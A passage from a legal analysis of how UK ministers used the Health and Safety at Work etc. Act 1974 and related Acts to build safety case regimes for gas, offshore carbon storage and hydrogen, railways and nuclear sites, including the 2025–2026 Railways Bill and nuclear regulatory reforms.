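Section 2 of the *Offshore Safety Act 1992* made similar changes to the law on gas and onshore pipelines. It added a general purpose of protecting the public from dangers from the "transmission, distribution, supply or use of gas". Other new purposes covered the construction and operation of pipelines, and prompt warnings to those who would have to respond to a leak or fire.

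Parliament had already widened the 1974 Act for gas once, when section 18(1) of the Gas Act 1986 added the purpose of protecting the public from the dangers of gas supplied through pipes. Ullswater explained that this left out liquefied petroleum gas delivered in tanks and cylinders. Existing regulations did not consistently protect people who used this gas from incompetent gas fitters, so the 1992 Act replaced the 1986 purpose with a broader one.

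Section 2 also gave HSC and HSE responsibility for safety standards on the pressure, purity and smell of gas, which the Energy Secretary had kept control of under the Gas Act. If the pressure falls too low, the flame in a boiler can go out, and gas may then escape and explode. The part of section 2 that allowed health and safety regulations to replace the Gas Act standards came into force on 1 March 1996.

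The Gas Safety (Management) Regulations 1996 then brought safety cases to the gas network. A company may not convey gas through the network until it has prepared a safety case and HSE has accepted it. The regulations also set standards for the gas. Ministers could probably have required the safety cases under the 1986 purpose, or even the original purpose of protecting the public from work activities, but they needed section 2 to replace the old gas standards with regulations under the 1974 Act.

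The rules for pipelines are lighter. According to HSE's guidance to its inspectors on *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005*, offshore pipelines do not need safety cases. Under the Pipelines Safety Regulations 1996, the operator of a major accident hazard pipeline must notify HSE before building or using it, and keep a document on how the operator will prevent major accidents. HSE does not have to accept this document before the pipeline can open.

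### Carbon dioxide and hydrogen

By 2025, these rules no longer fitted some of the industries that wanted to work offshore. HSE (2026) explained in its consultation response that ministers had written them mainly for oil and natural gas. The 2013 Order under section 84(3) gave HSE jurisdiction over offshore carbon dioxide storage only when the carbon dioxide was a gas, not when it was a liquid or supercritical (a state with properties of both). The Order also did not cover hydrogen production at sea.

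HSE consulted from June to August 2025 and received 77 responses, most of them supportive. It proposed to require emergency shutdown valves at offshore installations for major accident hazard pipelines that carry carbon dioxide and are at least 40 millimetres wide. Nine respondents wanted the requirement to depend on risk instead of width, but HSE decided to go ahead with its proposal.

Respondents had more influence over the cost estimate and the inspection rule. HSE estimated that a pipeline operator would spend about £28,000 on its accident prevention document, but raised the figure by 25% after 12 respondents said it was too low. HSE also proposed that wind farm operators should provide transport for inspectors. Many respondents objected that helicopters could not safely serve some sites, and HSE explained in a bulletin that the final rule therefore does not specify the type of transport.

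The Order extended the 1974 Act to activities at sea that it had not covered. The regulations that took effect in April 2026 applied the safety case rules to those activities and amended the rules on pipelines, fires, management and wells. HSE alone decides whether to accept safety cases for carbon storage and offshore hydrogen, but for oil and gas it still shares that decision with the Secretary of State.

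UK Parliament lists the 1974 Act as the only enabling Act for the 2026 regulations. This gives some support to the view that offshore safety cases can rest on the 1974 Act alone, but it is not conclusive. The purposes that the Offshore Safety Act added in 1992 are now part of the 1974 Act's general purposes, so ministers can rely on them without naming the later Act.

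## Railways

The Railways Act 1993, which privatised British Rail, also brought railway safety fully into the system of the 1974 Act. Ministers then used health and safety regulations to introduce railway safety cases in 1994, to change who accepted them in 2000, and to replace them with safety certificates in 2006. The 2000 and 2006 changes did not need a new Act, although Parliament passed one when the government changed the safety regulator.

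### Why privatisation called for new safety rules

Before privatisation, British Rail ran both the main line tracks and nearly all the trains on them. The managers who controlled the signals and those who trained the drivers worked for the same organisation, which could settle any disagreement by giving an order. At privatisation, Railtrack took over the tracks and signals, and other companies ran the trains. An accident could then involve one company's driver, another's signal and a contractor's repair.

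Much of *The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 1994* deals with how separate companies would cooperate on safety. Each company had to explain how it would pass safety information to the others and take part in their accident investigations. Before Railtrack let a company run trains on its lines, the company had to agree in writing to comply with any reasonable request that affected Railtrack's safety duties, whereas an internal instruction would have been enough within British Rail.

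Private companies might also have a financial reason to neglect safety. Officials in Northern Ireland, who were preparing for private train operators of their own, wrote in the explanatory notes to the *Railway Safety Act (Northern Ireland) 2002* that they could not risk "the profit motive tempting the private sector to cut corners".

### What section 117 did

Section 117 of the *Railways Act 1993* made much the same changes for railways as the Offshore Safety Act had made for oil platforms the year before. It made older railway safety laws "existing statutory provisions" under the 1974 Act, let ministers replace them under section 15 of that Act, and added to the Act's general purposes.

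The older laws were twelve Acts or parts of Acts, from an 1839 Act on level crossings to part of the Transport and Works Act 1992. Section 117 also covered safety rules that implemented a 1991 European directive on the development of the railways. Ministers could now repeal or modify all of these by regulations. As with the offshore laws, section 15 regulations could do anything that rules under the old laws could have done.

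Section 117 removed parts of the Transport and Works Act's separate rules on consultation and on consent to prosecutions, because the 1974 Act's rules would apply instead.

The change also affected what a company had to show in its safety case. The 1994 regulations required the company to demonstrate that its management system would ensure compliance with the "relevant statutory provisions", the whole body of law that inspectors enforce under the 1974 Act. Section 117 had just added the old railway Acts to that body, so a safety case had to cover compliance with any of those Acts that applied to the company, as well as with the modern general duties.

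### Whether the original purposes already covered railways

Section 117(2) of the *Railways Act 1993* lists two general purposes:

- to secure the proper construction and safe operation of transport systems and their vehicles
- to protect the public, "whether passengers or not", from personal injury and other risks that arise from building and operating those systems

They apply to railways, tramways, trolley vehicles and other guided transport, including railways with tracks too narrow to meet the usual legal definition.

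The subsection begins with an unusual condition: "If to any extent they would not do so apart from this subsection". "They" are the general purposes of the 1974 Act. Parliament thereby filled any gap in how those purposes covered railway safety, without deciding whether a gap existed. A train company therefore could not defeat a safety rule by arguing that railways were outside the 1974 Act.

The Act's original purposes probably covered most railway accidents. Drivers and signallers are at work, so the purpose of protecting other people from the risks of work covered passengers and motorists at level crossings. The 1994 regulations were also mainly about people. A company had to describe its operating and maintenance procedures only to the extent that they affected people's health and safety. A minister who relied on the 1974 purposes alone could probably have required much the same safety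 case.

The new purposes matter more for unusual cases. The 1974 Act does not generally treat unpaid volunteers as "at work", so the original purposes might not have covered a heritage railway with no paid staff. They also gave little support for rules to protect property. An empty train that rolled out of a siding at night and wrecked a bridge might not endanger anyone, but a rule to prevent this would help secure the "safe operation" of the railway.

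The only direct evidence of what the drafters thought is a footnote in the 1994 regulations, which states that section 117 "extended" the general purposes. This suggests that they thought the section had added something, but the footnote does not specify what, and a footnote does not settle a legal question. In any case, ministers did not use the full scope of the new purposes. Their safety case rules excluded trams, maintenance and goods depots, and railways inside factories, mines, quarries and harbours unless those railways carried fare-paying passengers.

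### The chain of acceptance

*The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 1994* divided the job of accepting safety cases between HSE and the "infrastructure controller", the company that controlled the tracks and signals. On the main line this was Railtrack. HSE accepted Railtrack's safety case, and Railtrack accepted those of the companies that ran trains on its lines. If a train used lines with two controllers, its operator needed acceptance from both. If a controller ran its own trains, HSE accepted its safety case directly.

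The controller accepted a station operator's safety case if the controller owned the station and controlled all the tracks serving it. Otherwise HSE decided whether to accept the safety case, after considering the controller's views.

Railtrack could not accept anyone else's safety case until HSE had accepted its own. Railtrack's safety case had to explain how it would examine other companies' cases, what criteria it would use, and how it would make sure the companies followed their procedures afterwards. HSE therefore approved Railtrack's method of checking train companies but did not check most of the companies itself. A train company had to have its safety case accepted at least 28 days before it started running trains.

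HSE and Railtrack also applied different tests. HSE had to be satisfied with the whole argument for health and safety, while Railtrack had to be satisfied only that the train company's procedures would allow Railtrack to meet its own legal duties. Railtrack therefore had good reason to ask whether drivers would obey signals, since a collision could put Railtrack in breach of the law, but less reason to ask about a danger confined to one carriage, such as a faulty water boiler in a buffet car.

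Giving Railtrack this role made some sense because it knew its own lines, had legal duties to protect people on them, and spared HSE from assessing every train company. But those companies paid Railtrack to use its tracks. Railtrack might accept a weak safety case to keep a customer, or demand expensive precautions from a train company to make its own duties easier.

The regulations let a train company challenge Railtrack's refusal of its safety case, but gave nobody a similar right to challenge an acceptance. Railtrack had to give reasons for a refusal, and the company then had 28 days to ask the Secretary of State to accept the case instead. The company could do the same if Railtrack took an unreasonably long time to decide. The Secretary of State had to take account of any advice from HSC. HSE received a copy of the safety case once Railtrack had accepted it, but the regulations did not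 let HSE reverse the decision or order the company to revise the document. To intervene, HSE would have had to use its general powers, such as issuing a prohibition notice.

### Ladbroke Grove and the 2000 regulations

On 5 October 1999, two commuter trains collided at Ladbroke Grove in London, killing 31 people and injuring more than 400 (Turner, 2024). One of them, a Thames Trains service, had passed a red signal. Lord Cullen, who had led the Piper Alpha inquiry, led the inquiry into the collision under section 14 of the 1974 Act.

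The crash intensified criticism of Railtrack's role, in which a company with shareholders decided whether its own customers were safe enough to run trains. But it is not clear that this conflict of interest was to blame. The inquiry criticised both the driver's training and the poor visibility of the signal. Railtrack was responsible for accepting Thames Trains' safety case, which covered staff competence, while HSE was responsible for accepting Railtrack's, which covered signalling. Having HSE accept every safety case would remove the conflict of interest, but HSE could still fail to notice a badly placed signal.

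Ministers made the change before Lord Cullen had finished. Under *The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 2000*, HSE decided whether to accept every safety case, including those of train and station operators. Railtrack became an adviser, and the process had several steps:

1. The train company sent its safety case to HSE and Railtrack at the same time.
2. Railtrack obtained a report on it from an assessment body.
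3. Railtrack examined the safety case itself and sent HSE a recommendation, with the report and a record of its own checks.
4. HSE considered the recommendation and made the decision. It had to give reasons if it disagreed with Railtrack or refused the safety case.

Railtrack could not block a company by doing nothing, because HSE could set Railtrack a deadline of at least 28 days, or decide without its recommendation after giving reasonable notice. Before submitting its own safety case, Railtrack had to obtain a report on it from an assessment body.

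The 2000 regulations also gave HSE more control after it had accepted a safety case. It could order a company to revise its safety case, as long as it gave reasons and at least 28 days to respond. Railtrack had to arrange audits of itself and the train companies at least once a year and send the reports to HSE. A company could appeal to the Secretary of State against a refusal or an order to revise.

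The 1974 Act already allowed for these substantial changes. Section 15(4)(a), which had supported Railtrack's role in 1994, also let ministers give that role to HSE.

Lord Cullen published the second part of his report in September 2001. It made 74 recommendations on managing and regulating rail safety, and the government accepted them all immediately, according to Railway Gazette's *Safety regulation to be expanded*. Further changes to the safety case regulations in 2003 prepared for a new Rail Safety and Standards Board. The board replaced an organisation that had been a subsidiary of Railtrack, according to Railway Gazette's *RSSB launched*. Other reforms needed an Act, and Parliament used the Railways and Transport Safety Act 2003 to create the Rail Accident Investigation Branch, which investigates accidents independently of the safety regulator.

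### From safety cases to safety certificates

The Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations 2006 ended the railway safety case regime. They implemented the European Railway Safety Directive, which required companies to have a safety management system, meaning the policies, risk assessments, training, audits and other arrangements they use to control their risks. On the main line, a train operator now needs a safety certificate, and whoever manages the tracks needs a safety authorisation.

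| | 1994 regulations | 2000 regulations | 2006 regulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a main line train operator needed | An accepted safety case | An accepted safety case | A safety certificate |
| Who decided | Usually the infrastructure controller | HSE | ORR |
| What the infrastructure controller needed | An accepted safety case | An accepted safety case | A safety authorisation |
| Who decided | HSE | HSE | ORR |

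A safety case was an argument that a particular operation would be safe, whereas the new certificate shows that the regulator is satisfied with the company's management system. But the two regimes overlapped a great deal, because the 1994 regulations had already required companies to prove that their management systems were adequate, and much of what went into a safety case described those systems. The new regime also kept the most important rule, that a company cannot run main line trains until it has satisfied the regulator.

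The directive was one reason for the change. According to a memorandum published by ORR, the change was also an opportunity to consolidate existing regulations, which differed in what they covered and how they applied. The government also wanted to reduce regulation.

ORR, then the Office of Rail Regulation, took over rail safety from HSE on 1 April 2006. It had previously been an economic regulator, concerned with matters such as access to the tracks. The transfer required both the Railways Act 2005 and separate regulations on who would enforce safety law. Ministers could already choose the enforcing authority by regulations under section 15(3)(c) of the 1974 Act. The 2005 Act was needed because ORR also took over the job of proposing new railway safety regulations, which the 1974 Act had given to HSC.

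### What ministers could change without an Act

Within twelve years, ministers created a safety case regime for the railways, changed who made the decisions and then abolished it. Parliament did not have to repeal anything, because no Act required ministers to keep the regime. Section 117 made railway safety one of the purposes of the 1974 Act but did not mention safety cases.

After Ladbroke Grove, ministers could use regulations to correct a weakness in the rules by removing Railtrack's power to accept safety cases, without waiting for parliamentary time. But they could also have used regulations to weaken the rules. Parliament's right to annul regulations and the passage on standards in section 1(2) would have given little protection against this, as the dispute over the mines regulations had shown.

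The change in 2006 is only partial evidence of how freely ministers could act, because the directive required Britain to introduce certificates and authorisations whatever ministers thought of safety cases. The recital of the 2006 regulations also shows that ministers followed HSC's proposals "without modifications" after HSC had consulted. Ministers did use their discretion on a smaller matter, when they amended other legislation under section 80 of the 1974 Act and decided that it was not appropriate to consult anyone about those amendments.

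Since leaving the European Union, Britain has had more choice in how it regulates railway safety. Ministers could probably bring back railway safety cases under section 15 alone, because section 117 removed any doubt that railway safety falls within the 1974 Act's purposes. Their legal position is stronger here than it is for the environmental rules for chemical plants.

### The Railways Bill

The government is now reversing much of the reorganisation that led to railway safety cases. The Passenger Railway Services (Public Ownership) Act 2024 began returning train services to public ownership. The Railways Bill, introduced in November 2025, would create Great British Railways, a public body to run the tracks and most passenger trains. The Department for Transport's *Railways Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026) describe the aim as bringing "track and train" together. The Bill reached the House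 of Lords in June 2026, and the government was still proposing amendments on 9 November, according to the Department for Transport's *Railways Bill veterans and service personnel amendment* (2026).

The Bill would greatly change ORR's economic role but not directly affect its health and safety role, according to ORR's briefing *What the Railways Bill means for the role of ORR* (revised June 2026). ORR would continue to regulate safety on the main line, the London Underground, trams and heritage railways. Great British Railways would take over many decisions about who can use the tracks and what they pay, and ORR would hear appeals. ORR would also lose its power to fine the track operator for breaching its licence.

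The Bill would give ORR new duties, including promoting rail freight and considering the cost to public funds. These duties would not apply to ORR's health and safety functions, so they would not require an inspector to weigh the benefits to freight when deciding whether to stop a dangerous train. ORR would still have to take safety into account in its other work, and when monitoring Great British Railways it would consider how that body was helping to improve safety.

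Parliament can reorganise the industry through the Bill and leave the safety regime largely alone, because the safety certificates and authorisations come from separate regulations under the 1974 Act. In 1993 the old safety laws fitted the new industry less well, and Parliament used section 117 to let ministers replace them.

Putting most tracks and trains under one organisation would also reduce the original need for rules about how separate companies work together, but would not remove it. ORR expects about 40 organisations outside Great British Railways to keep using its network, including freight companies and the Scottish and Welsh passenger operators. They account for about a quarter of the distance trains travel and a third of passenger journeys. An accident in which a freight train passed a red signal could still involve one organisation's driver and another's track.

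### Northern Ireland's separate Act

The Northern Ireland Assembly passed the *Railway Safety Act (Northern Ireland) 2002* to provide for railway safety cases, instead of relying on the Health and Safety at Work (Northern Ireland) Order 1978, which largely follows the 1974 Act.

Much of the existing railway law dated from before 1872. According to the explanatory notes, officials had long known it was out of date but saw no urgent need to replace it while the railways were in the public sector. After three minor accidents in 1998, Northern Ireland Railways commissioned a review from the consultancy A D Little, which recommended new legislation. Major crashes in England had also made the public more concerned about rail safety. The government then planned a partnership that would let private companies run trains, and wanted effective safety law in place first.

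The notes describe the new system as following the model in Great Britain, but their account of the background does not explain why general health and safety law was not enough. The most likely reason is that Northern Ireland had no equivalent of section 117. That section changed Part I of the 1974 Act, which generally does not apply in Northern Ireland. The 1978 Order could probably have supported basic rules to protect passengers and staff, but replacing the Victorian railway laws would have been harder. If the Assembly had to legislate for that anyway, a separate railway Act was a reasonable choice. It may also have suited officials to keep these powers with the department responsible for transport, although the notes do not mention this.

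Members of the Northern Ireland Assembly voted for an Act specifically about railway safety, which Parliament had not done in 1974, but the separate Act did not give them much more control over the details. It was meant to provide powers to make railway safety regulations, with lighter rules for small heritage railways, where the risks were lower, and it left the content of a safety case to later regulations. Northern Ireland also implemented the European Railway Safety Directive by regulations in 2006, the same year as Great Britain.

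## Nuclear sites: a licensing Act alongside the 1974 Act

Nuclear operators must write safety cases under the conditions of their site licences, not under health and safety regulations. The regulator grants these licences under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965 and can change the conditions without going to ministers or Parliament. From 1975 to 2014 this licensing system was part of the law enforced under the 1974 Act, and ministers used section 15 to amend it. The Energy Act 2013 then gave nuclear safety its own regulator and its own power to make regulations. That separation has complicated one of the nuclear reforms the government announced in 2026.

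### The site licence

Parliament first required licences for nuclear reactors in 1959, two years after a serious reactor fire at Windscale in Cumbria. The current law is the *Nuclear Installations Act 1965*. Under section 1, nobody may use a site to install or operate a reactor without a licence, unless the reactor is part of a ship or other means of transport. Ministers can make regulations extending the ban to other installations, such as plants that process or store nuclear fuel. Anyone in Great Britain who breaks the ban can go to prison for up to two years.

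The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) grants the licences in Great Britain, after consulting the environmental regulator. Only a company or other corporate body can hold one. Licences are not transferable, so a company that buys a nuclear site needs a new one. ONR can revoke a licence at any time, but the company still has its responsibilities, and ONR can still direct it to prevent injury or damage from radiation at the site.

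Fusion plants have not needed a site licence since September 2024, when an amendment in the Energy Act 2023 took effect. They still have to comply with the general duties in the 1974 Act.

### The licence conditions on safety cases

The licensing sections of the 1965 Act do not mention safety cases. Section 4 requires ONR to attach whatever conditions it considers "necessary or desirable in the interests of safety" when it grants a licence, and allows it to add more later. Like Schedule 3 to the 1974 Act, the section gives a non-exhaustive list, which includes conditions on the design and operation of plant, radiation monitoring and emergencies.

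ONR uses a standard set of 36 conditions. Three of them contain most of the safety case duty:

- Condition 14 requires the company to have adequate arrangements for producing and assessing safety cases, from the design of an installation to its decommissioning.
- Condition 15 requires it to review and reassess those safety cases periodically.
- Condition 23 requires an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. The safety case must identify the limits within which the operation is safe, and the company must keep to them.

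Suppose a safety case shows that a reactor's fuel could fail above a certain temperature. The company must set a limit that keeps the fuel below that temperature, which becomes an operating rule. Running the reactor beyond that limit would breach condition 23. The company would be guilty of an offence under section 4 of the *Nuclear Installations Act 1965*, and so would anyone with duties on the site who committed the breach. The offshore regulations make oil companies follow their own procedures in much the same way.

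Condition 14 makes the company responsible for having its safety cases assessed. Unlike the offshore rules, it does not require the regulator to accept them. ONR can ask to see the documents, and other conditions let it choose points at which work must stop until it consents. For example, ONR can require a company to get consent before restarting a reactor after a maintenance shutdown. ONR can therefore concentrate on the riskiest steps without having to formally approve every safety case.

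### Who can change the duty

| | Licence conditions | Health and safety regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the change | ONR, in writing | The Secretary of State, by statutory instrument |
| What it must serve | Safety, or the handling, treatment and disposal of nuclear matter | One or more of the general purposes of the 1974 Act |
| Required consultation | The environmental regulator, if the change affects radioactive waste | Depends on who proposes the change, but always includes ONR |
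| Parliament's role | None | Either House can usually annul the regulations |
| Who is bound | One licence holder and people with duties on its site | Everyone the regulations cover |

Changing a licence condition can be much faster than making regulations. The offshore safety case regulations came two years after Lord Cullen's report on Piper Alpha, whereas ONR could in principle add a condition the same day it found a serious gap in the safety case duty at one reactor. A change for the whole industry would take longer, because ONR would have to amend each licence.

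ONR writes the conditions, judges whether companies have met them and enforces them, so a company has good reason to want an independent check. But unlike the offshore rules, the sections on granting licences and attaching conditions give the company no right of appeal. It could ask a court to quash a condition that had nothing to do with safety, but a judge would probably be reluctant to overrule ONR on a technical question.

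Workers have a slightly stronger position under the 1965 Act than under the 1974 Act. Section 4(9) requires ONR to consider what any organisation representing people with duties on a licensed site tells it about the conditions there. ONR must therefore consider what a trade union says, but the union cannot require it to make a change. Section 50 of the 1974 Act gives unions no such right when ministers make regulations.

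### How the 1974 Act absorbed nuclear licensing

Parliament listed the licensing sections of the 1965 Act in Schedule 1 to the 1974 Act. This let HSE enforce them and let ministers amend them under section 15, so Parliament did not have to rewrite nuclear law in the 1974 Act.

Ministers soon used this power, signing *The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 Etc. (Repeals and Modifications) Regulations 1974* on 9 December 1974 and laying them before Parliament two days later. The regulations took effect on 1 January 1975, the day HSE came into being. They moved the power to license nuclear sites from the Secretary of State to HSE, mainly by replacing references to "the Minister" in the 1965 Act. Existing licences continued as if HSE had granted them.

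The recital cites both section 15(3)(a) and section 80(1). Ministers needed section 80 because the regulations also amended parts of the 1965 Act outside the licensing system. Ministers kept some control, since HSE needed the Secretary of State's consent before it included a term in a licence about when the company's duty to have financial cover for nuclear accidents would begin.

This was a major transfer of authority, and Parliament had only three weeks, including Christmas, to consider the regulations before they took effect. But the transfer followed naturally from Parliament's decision to place nuclear licensing within the law that HSE would enforce.

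*The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 (Repeal and Modifications) Regulations 1990* changed the substance of the law more, by repealing the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority's exemption from licensing. The Authority, the state body responsible for nuclear research, had been exempt even though it was running Windscale at the time of the 1957 fire. After the repeal, it needed licences for its reactors like any other operator.

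The exemption was in section 1 of the 1965 Act, so ministers could repeal it under section 15(3)(a). The repeal could have affected the Authority's duties, set out in another part of the Act, for premises it occupied or had once occupied. The regulations preserved those duties whether or not a site had a licence. The recital cites section 80 for changes "in consequence of or in connection with" the repeal. It also shows that HSC consulted on its proposals and that ministers then adopted them without modification.

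Ministers used regulations to end a privilege that Parliament had written into an Act. This made the law stricter, but they could have used the same power to relax it.

### Three sets of duties on one site

A nuclear site also has ordinary industrial hazards. Under section 69 of the *Energy Act 2013*, the 1974 Act's purposes at nuclear sites include protecting workers and other people, and controlling dangerous substances other than nuclear matter. The 1974 Act's general duties and the major hazard rules (COMAH) can therefore apply alongside the licence conditions.

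A nuclear power station may store chlorine for treating water. The general duties require the company to protect the worker who connects the delivery hose. If the site holds enough dangerous substances, COMAH requires measures to prevent a major leak and, above a higher threshold, a safety report. If a chlorine leak could overcome the staff in the reactor's control room, the nuclear safety case also covers it.

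The same leak could therefore appear in two documents for different reasons. COMAH does not cover radiation hazards, so the safety report would deal with chlorine poisoning, while the nuclear safety case would deal with loss of control of the reactor. ONR enforces all three sets of duties. A single safety regulator makes conflicting instructions less likely, but the company still has to decide which procedures each job needs.

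According to *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government's plan for reforming nuclear regulation, companies sometimes apply nuclear procedures to ordinary hazards that have no bearing on nuclear safety, such as those from scaffolding and lifting equipment. Scaffolding around the chlorine tank could hurt workers if it fell, but it would normally need no special nuclear procedure unless it could fall on the reactor's emergency power supply.

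The government wants companies and regulators to review these arrangements and stop applying licence conditions to facilities where they are irrelevant. ONR should not need new legislation for this, because section 4 of the 1965 Act already lets it vary or revoke conditions, but it is difficult to decide correctly that a hazard is irrelevant to nuclear safety.

### What the Energy Act 2013 changed

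ONR began as part of HSE and became a separate public body on 1 April 2014 under the Energy Act 2013. Its five purposes are nuclear safety, conventional health and safety at nuclear sites, security, transport of radioactive material, and safeguards, which are checks that civil nuclear material is not diverted to weapons.

The Energy Act 2013 also removed the 1965 Act from Schedule 1 to the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. The licensing sections are now on a separate list in section 82 of the Energy Act, together with nuclear regulations and the Nuclear Safeguards Act 2000. Both Acts use the term "relevant statutory provisions" for the laws they cover, but it refers to a different list in each. A breach of a licence condition falls under the nuclear list, while a breach of the general duty to protect employees falls under the 1974 Act's list.

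Ministers also lost most of their power to make nuclear safety rules under section 15, because the Energy Act excluded nuclear safety and related purposes from it, subject to section 15(1B). They can still use section 15 to make rules on conventional safety at nuclear sites, such as a rule on ladders that applies to both power stations and warehouses.

Section 74 of the *Energy Act 2013* now lets ministers make "nuclear regulations" for nuclear safety itself. The power is closely modelled on section 15 of the 1974 Act. Regulations must serve stated purposes, and a schedule gives examples of what they may contain. They can create exemptions and defences, refer to documents that others may later revise, and amend certain Acts.

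There are several differences:

- Section 74 covers security, safeguards and transport as well as safety, so its purposes go beyond those of the 1974 Act.
- Ministers can use it to modify only the Nuclear Safeguards Act 2000 and the provisions of the 1965 Act on the nuclear list.
- Nuclear regulations can apply to what British citizens and companies do abroad.
- Ministers must create any offences in the regulations themselves, with a maximum of two years in prison. Under the 1974 Act, breaching health and safety regulations is automatically an offence.
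- Ministers must consult ONR, unless they are adopting its proposals unchanged. They have to consult HSE only if they would modify health and safety regulations.

Section 74 also allows nuclear regulations to require companies to obey ONR's directions. Ministers could probably use section 74 to put the safety case duty into regulations, as they have for oil platforms, but they have left the duty in the licence conditions. This keeps it easy to adapt to a particular reactor, but also means that Parliament has no vote on its contents.

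### Why ministers wanted a separate power

The explanatory notes to the *Energy Act 2013* justify the power by the need for flexibility and for a regime that can "react effectively in this evolving area". That need supports having a power to make regulations, but it is a weak reason for adding a new one, because ministers had already used section 15 to change the licensing authority in 1974 and to extend licensing to the Atomic Energy Authority in 1990.

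The wider purposes of section 74 are a better explanation. A rule to prevent the theft of plutonium might protect public health, but a rule about accounting for nuclear material under an international agreement has much less to do with safety at work. One power covering all of ONR's nuclear functions is simpler than using section 15 for some rules and other Acts for the rest.

The change also suited the new relationship between the two regulators. If nuclear safety had stayed under section 15, ministers would have had to keep involving HSE in rules it no longer enforced. Under section 74, ONR can take proposals straight to the minister. These reasons explain the new design, but they do not show that section 15 had failed as a basis for nuclear safety rules.

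### The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce

In February 2025 Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, announced a taskforce to review civil and defence nuclear regulation. John Fingleton, an economist who had run the Office of Fair Trading, led it. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), the taskforce's final report, came out in November with 47 recommendations. It described Britain as the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects and called regulation "central" to the decline of the country's nuclear industry.

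The Taskforce blamed government and industry as well as regulators. It found that several regulators could be involved in one project with none in charge, and that regulators often made costly decisions out of proportion to the risk. Much of the industry was close to a monopoly, so companies had little financial reason to challenge those decisions. Officials and managers could expect to be punished for failure but not rewarded for success.

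Fingleton also argued that safety cases should return to their original purpose as documents for the companies that run the plants, "not a paper exercise for regulatory approval". This is a serious criticism because the Robens committee had wanted industry to take responsibility for its own risks. If consultants write a safety case mainly to satisfy ONR, the people who run the reactor may not understand it.

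It is hard to check how common this problem is, because the Taskforce did not directly reference the consultation responses and supporting evidence for its case studies in the main text, partly so that people could speak openly. One of its costed examples, a water treatment plant that added about £60 million to the cost of Hinkley Point C, concerns environmental rules, not safety cases.

The Taskforce said it did not intend to weaken safety and described the industry's safety record as excellent. That record supports the view that some precautions may be excessive, but it could also be a result of those precautions, and the record alone is not enough to tell which.

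### What the government accepted

The government accepted all 47 recommendations in principle in November 2025 and published its plan in March 2026, but it rejected some of the Taskforce's detailed proposals. For instance, it refused to set new statutory deadlines for environmental permits because they might lead officials to reject good applications that needed only a little more time.

The plan promises shorter safety cases that companies own and understand. The new methods should be part of nuclear safety documents by summer 2027. This does not need an Act or regulations, because the conditions require safety cases to be adequate but do not specify their length. Companies can write shorter documents if ONR accepts that they are good enough.

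ONR's guidance therefore matters a great deal, and it includes a target of 0.02 millisieverts for the public's radiation dose from nuclear sites. The average person in Britain receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources, about 130 times as much. The UK government considers the target too cautious and argues that it leads to expensive upgrades with "no health benefits".

That argument goes slightly too far. The government is keeping the standard scientific model, which assumes that even a small dose carries some risk, in proportion to its size. Under this model, reducing a tiny dose still has a tiny benefit. The better argument is that the benefit is too small to justify the cost, which is the judgement that "reasonably practicable" already requires.

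The Taskforce wanted ministers to direct ONR to treat risks at or below the "broadly acceptable" level as already low enough, unless there were compelling reasons not to. The government decided to ask an expert panel first. Such a direction could change what a licensee has to prove in a safety case without changing the licence conditions.

### A new test of what is reasonably practicable

Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk* explains that the Taskforce recommended replacing the "grossly disproportionate" test with a test of what is proportionate. This change could affect every industry covered by the 1974 Act. The law firm points out that a judge in *Baker v Quantum* had already called the existing test "an unjustified gloss" on the wording of the law.

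Under the proposed test, a company would consider the hazard, the likelihood and scale of the harm, the cost and difficulty of the precaution, and official guidance. According to *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* (2026), an analysis by barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, the company would also consider whether the precaution might prevent a desirable activity. That would be a real change, because a company could argue that an expensive safety system should not be compulsory if it would stop a useful power station from being built.

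The Taskforce proposed making the change by regulations under section 50 of the 1974 Act, but that section covers consultation and gives no power to make regulations. The UK government plan relies on section 15 instead. Ministers intended to consult in summer 2026 and finish by the end of the year, and promised not to reduce protection for workers or the public.

Section 15 lets regulations modify the general duties for a particular class of case, and nuclear sites could be such a class. But the Energy Act excluded nuclear safety purposes from section 15, so ministers could use it to set a new test for reactor safety only if the test came within the qualification in section 15(1B). Section 74 of the Energy Act does cover nuclear safety, but its list of Acts that regulations can modify does not include the 1974 Act. A new test for reactors might therefore be outside both powers.

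If ministers changed the test for all industries to avoid this problem, they would have to explain how a change to every case could count as a change for a particular class of case. Oil companies, railways and chemical plants could also rely on the new test, although the Taskforce examined only the nuclear sector. 39 Essex Chambers suggests that the promised nuclear Bill may need to provide the power or amend the 1974 Act. Using the Bill would be safer and would let MPs debate and amend a test that affects millions of workers.

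### Which reforms need an Act

The table covers the reforms that bear most directly on safety regulation.

| Reform | Legal step | Government's target |
|---|---|---|
| One lead regulator for each major project | None | 31 March 2026 |
| Revised ONR guidance | None | December 2026 |
| Shorter safety cases | None | Summer 2027 |
| New definition of proportionality | Regulations, or possibly an Act | End of 2026 |
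| ONR to consider growth, climate and national security | An Act | End of 2027 |
| New charging system for ONR | Changes to several pieces of legislation | End of 2027 |
| Nuclear Commission to settle disputes between regulators | An Act | Fully working by summer 2028 |
| Merger of ONR with the defence nuclear regulator | An Act | End of 2028 |

The government says it will implement everything by the end of 2027, subject to parliamentary time, but its dates for the Commission and the merger are later. Parliament could pass the legislation by the end of 2027, and the new bodies could start work afterwards.

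The proposed duty to consider growth, climate and national security would allow ONR to take them into account in all its functions, including nuclear safety. The Railways Bill, by contrast, keeps the rail regulator's new duties out of its safety work. The nuclear proposal could help ONR to recognise that delaying a low-carbon power station also has disadvantages. It could also put an inspector under pressure to accept a weaker safety case because the country needs the electricity. Much will depend on whether the Act makes clear that safety comes first.

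### Critics and progress

Sophie Bolt, general secretary of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, argues that cutting regulation will make the industry more dangerous. In a statement published as Salisbury CND's *Sophie Bolt (CND)* (2026), she cites the accidents at Windscale, Chernobyl and Fukushima as the reason for the present rules. Those accidents are good evidence that nuclear power needs strict regulation, but they do not show that every current procedure reduces risk. Her argument is therefore stronger against weakening standards than against shortening documents.

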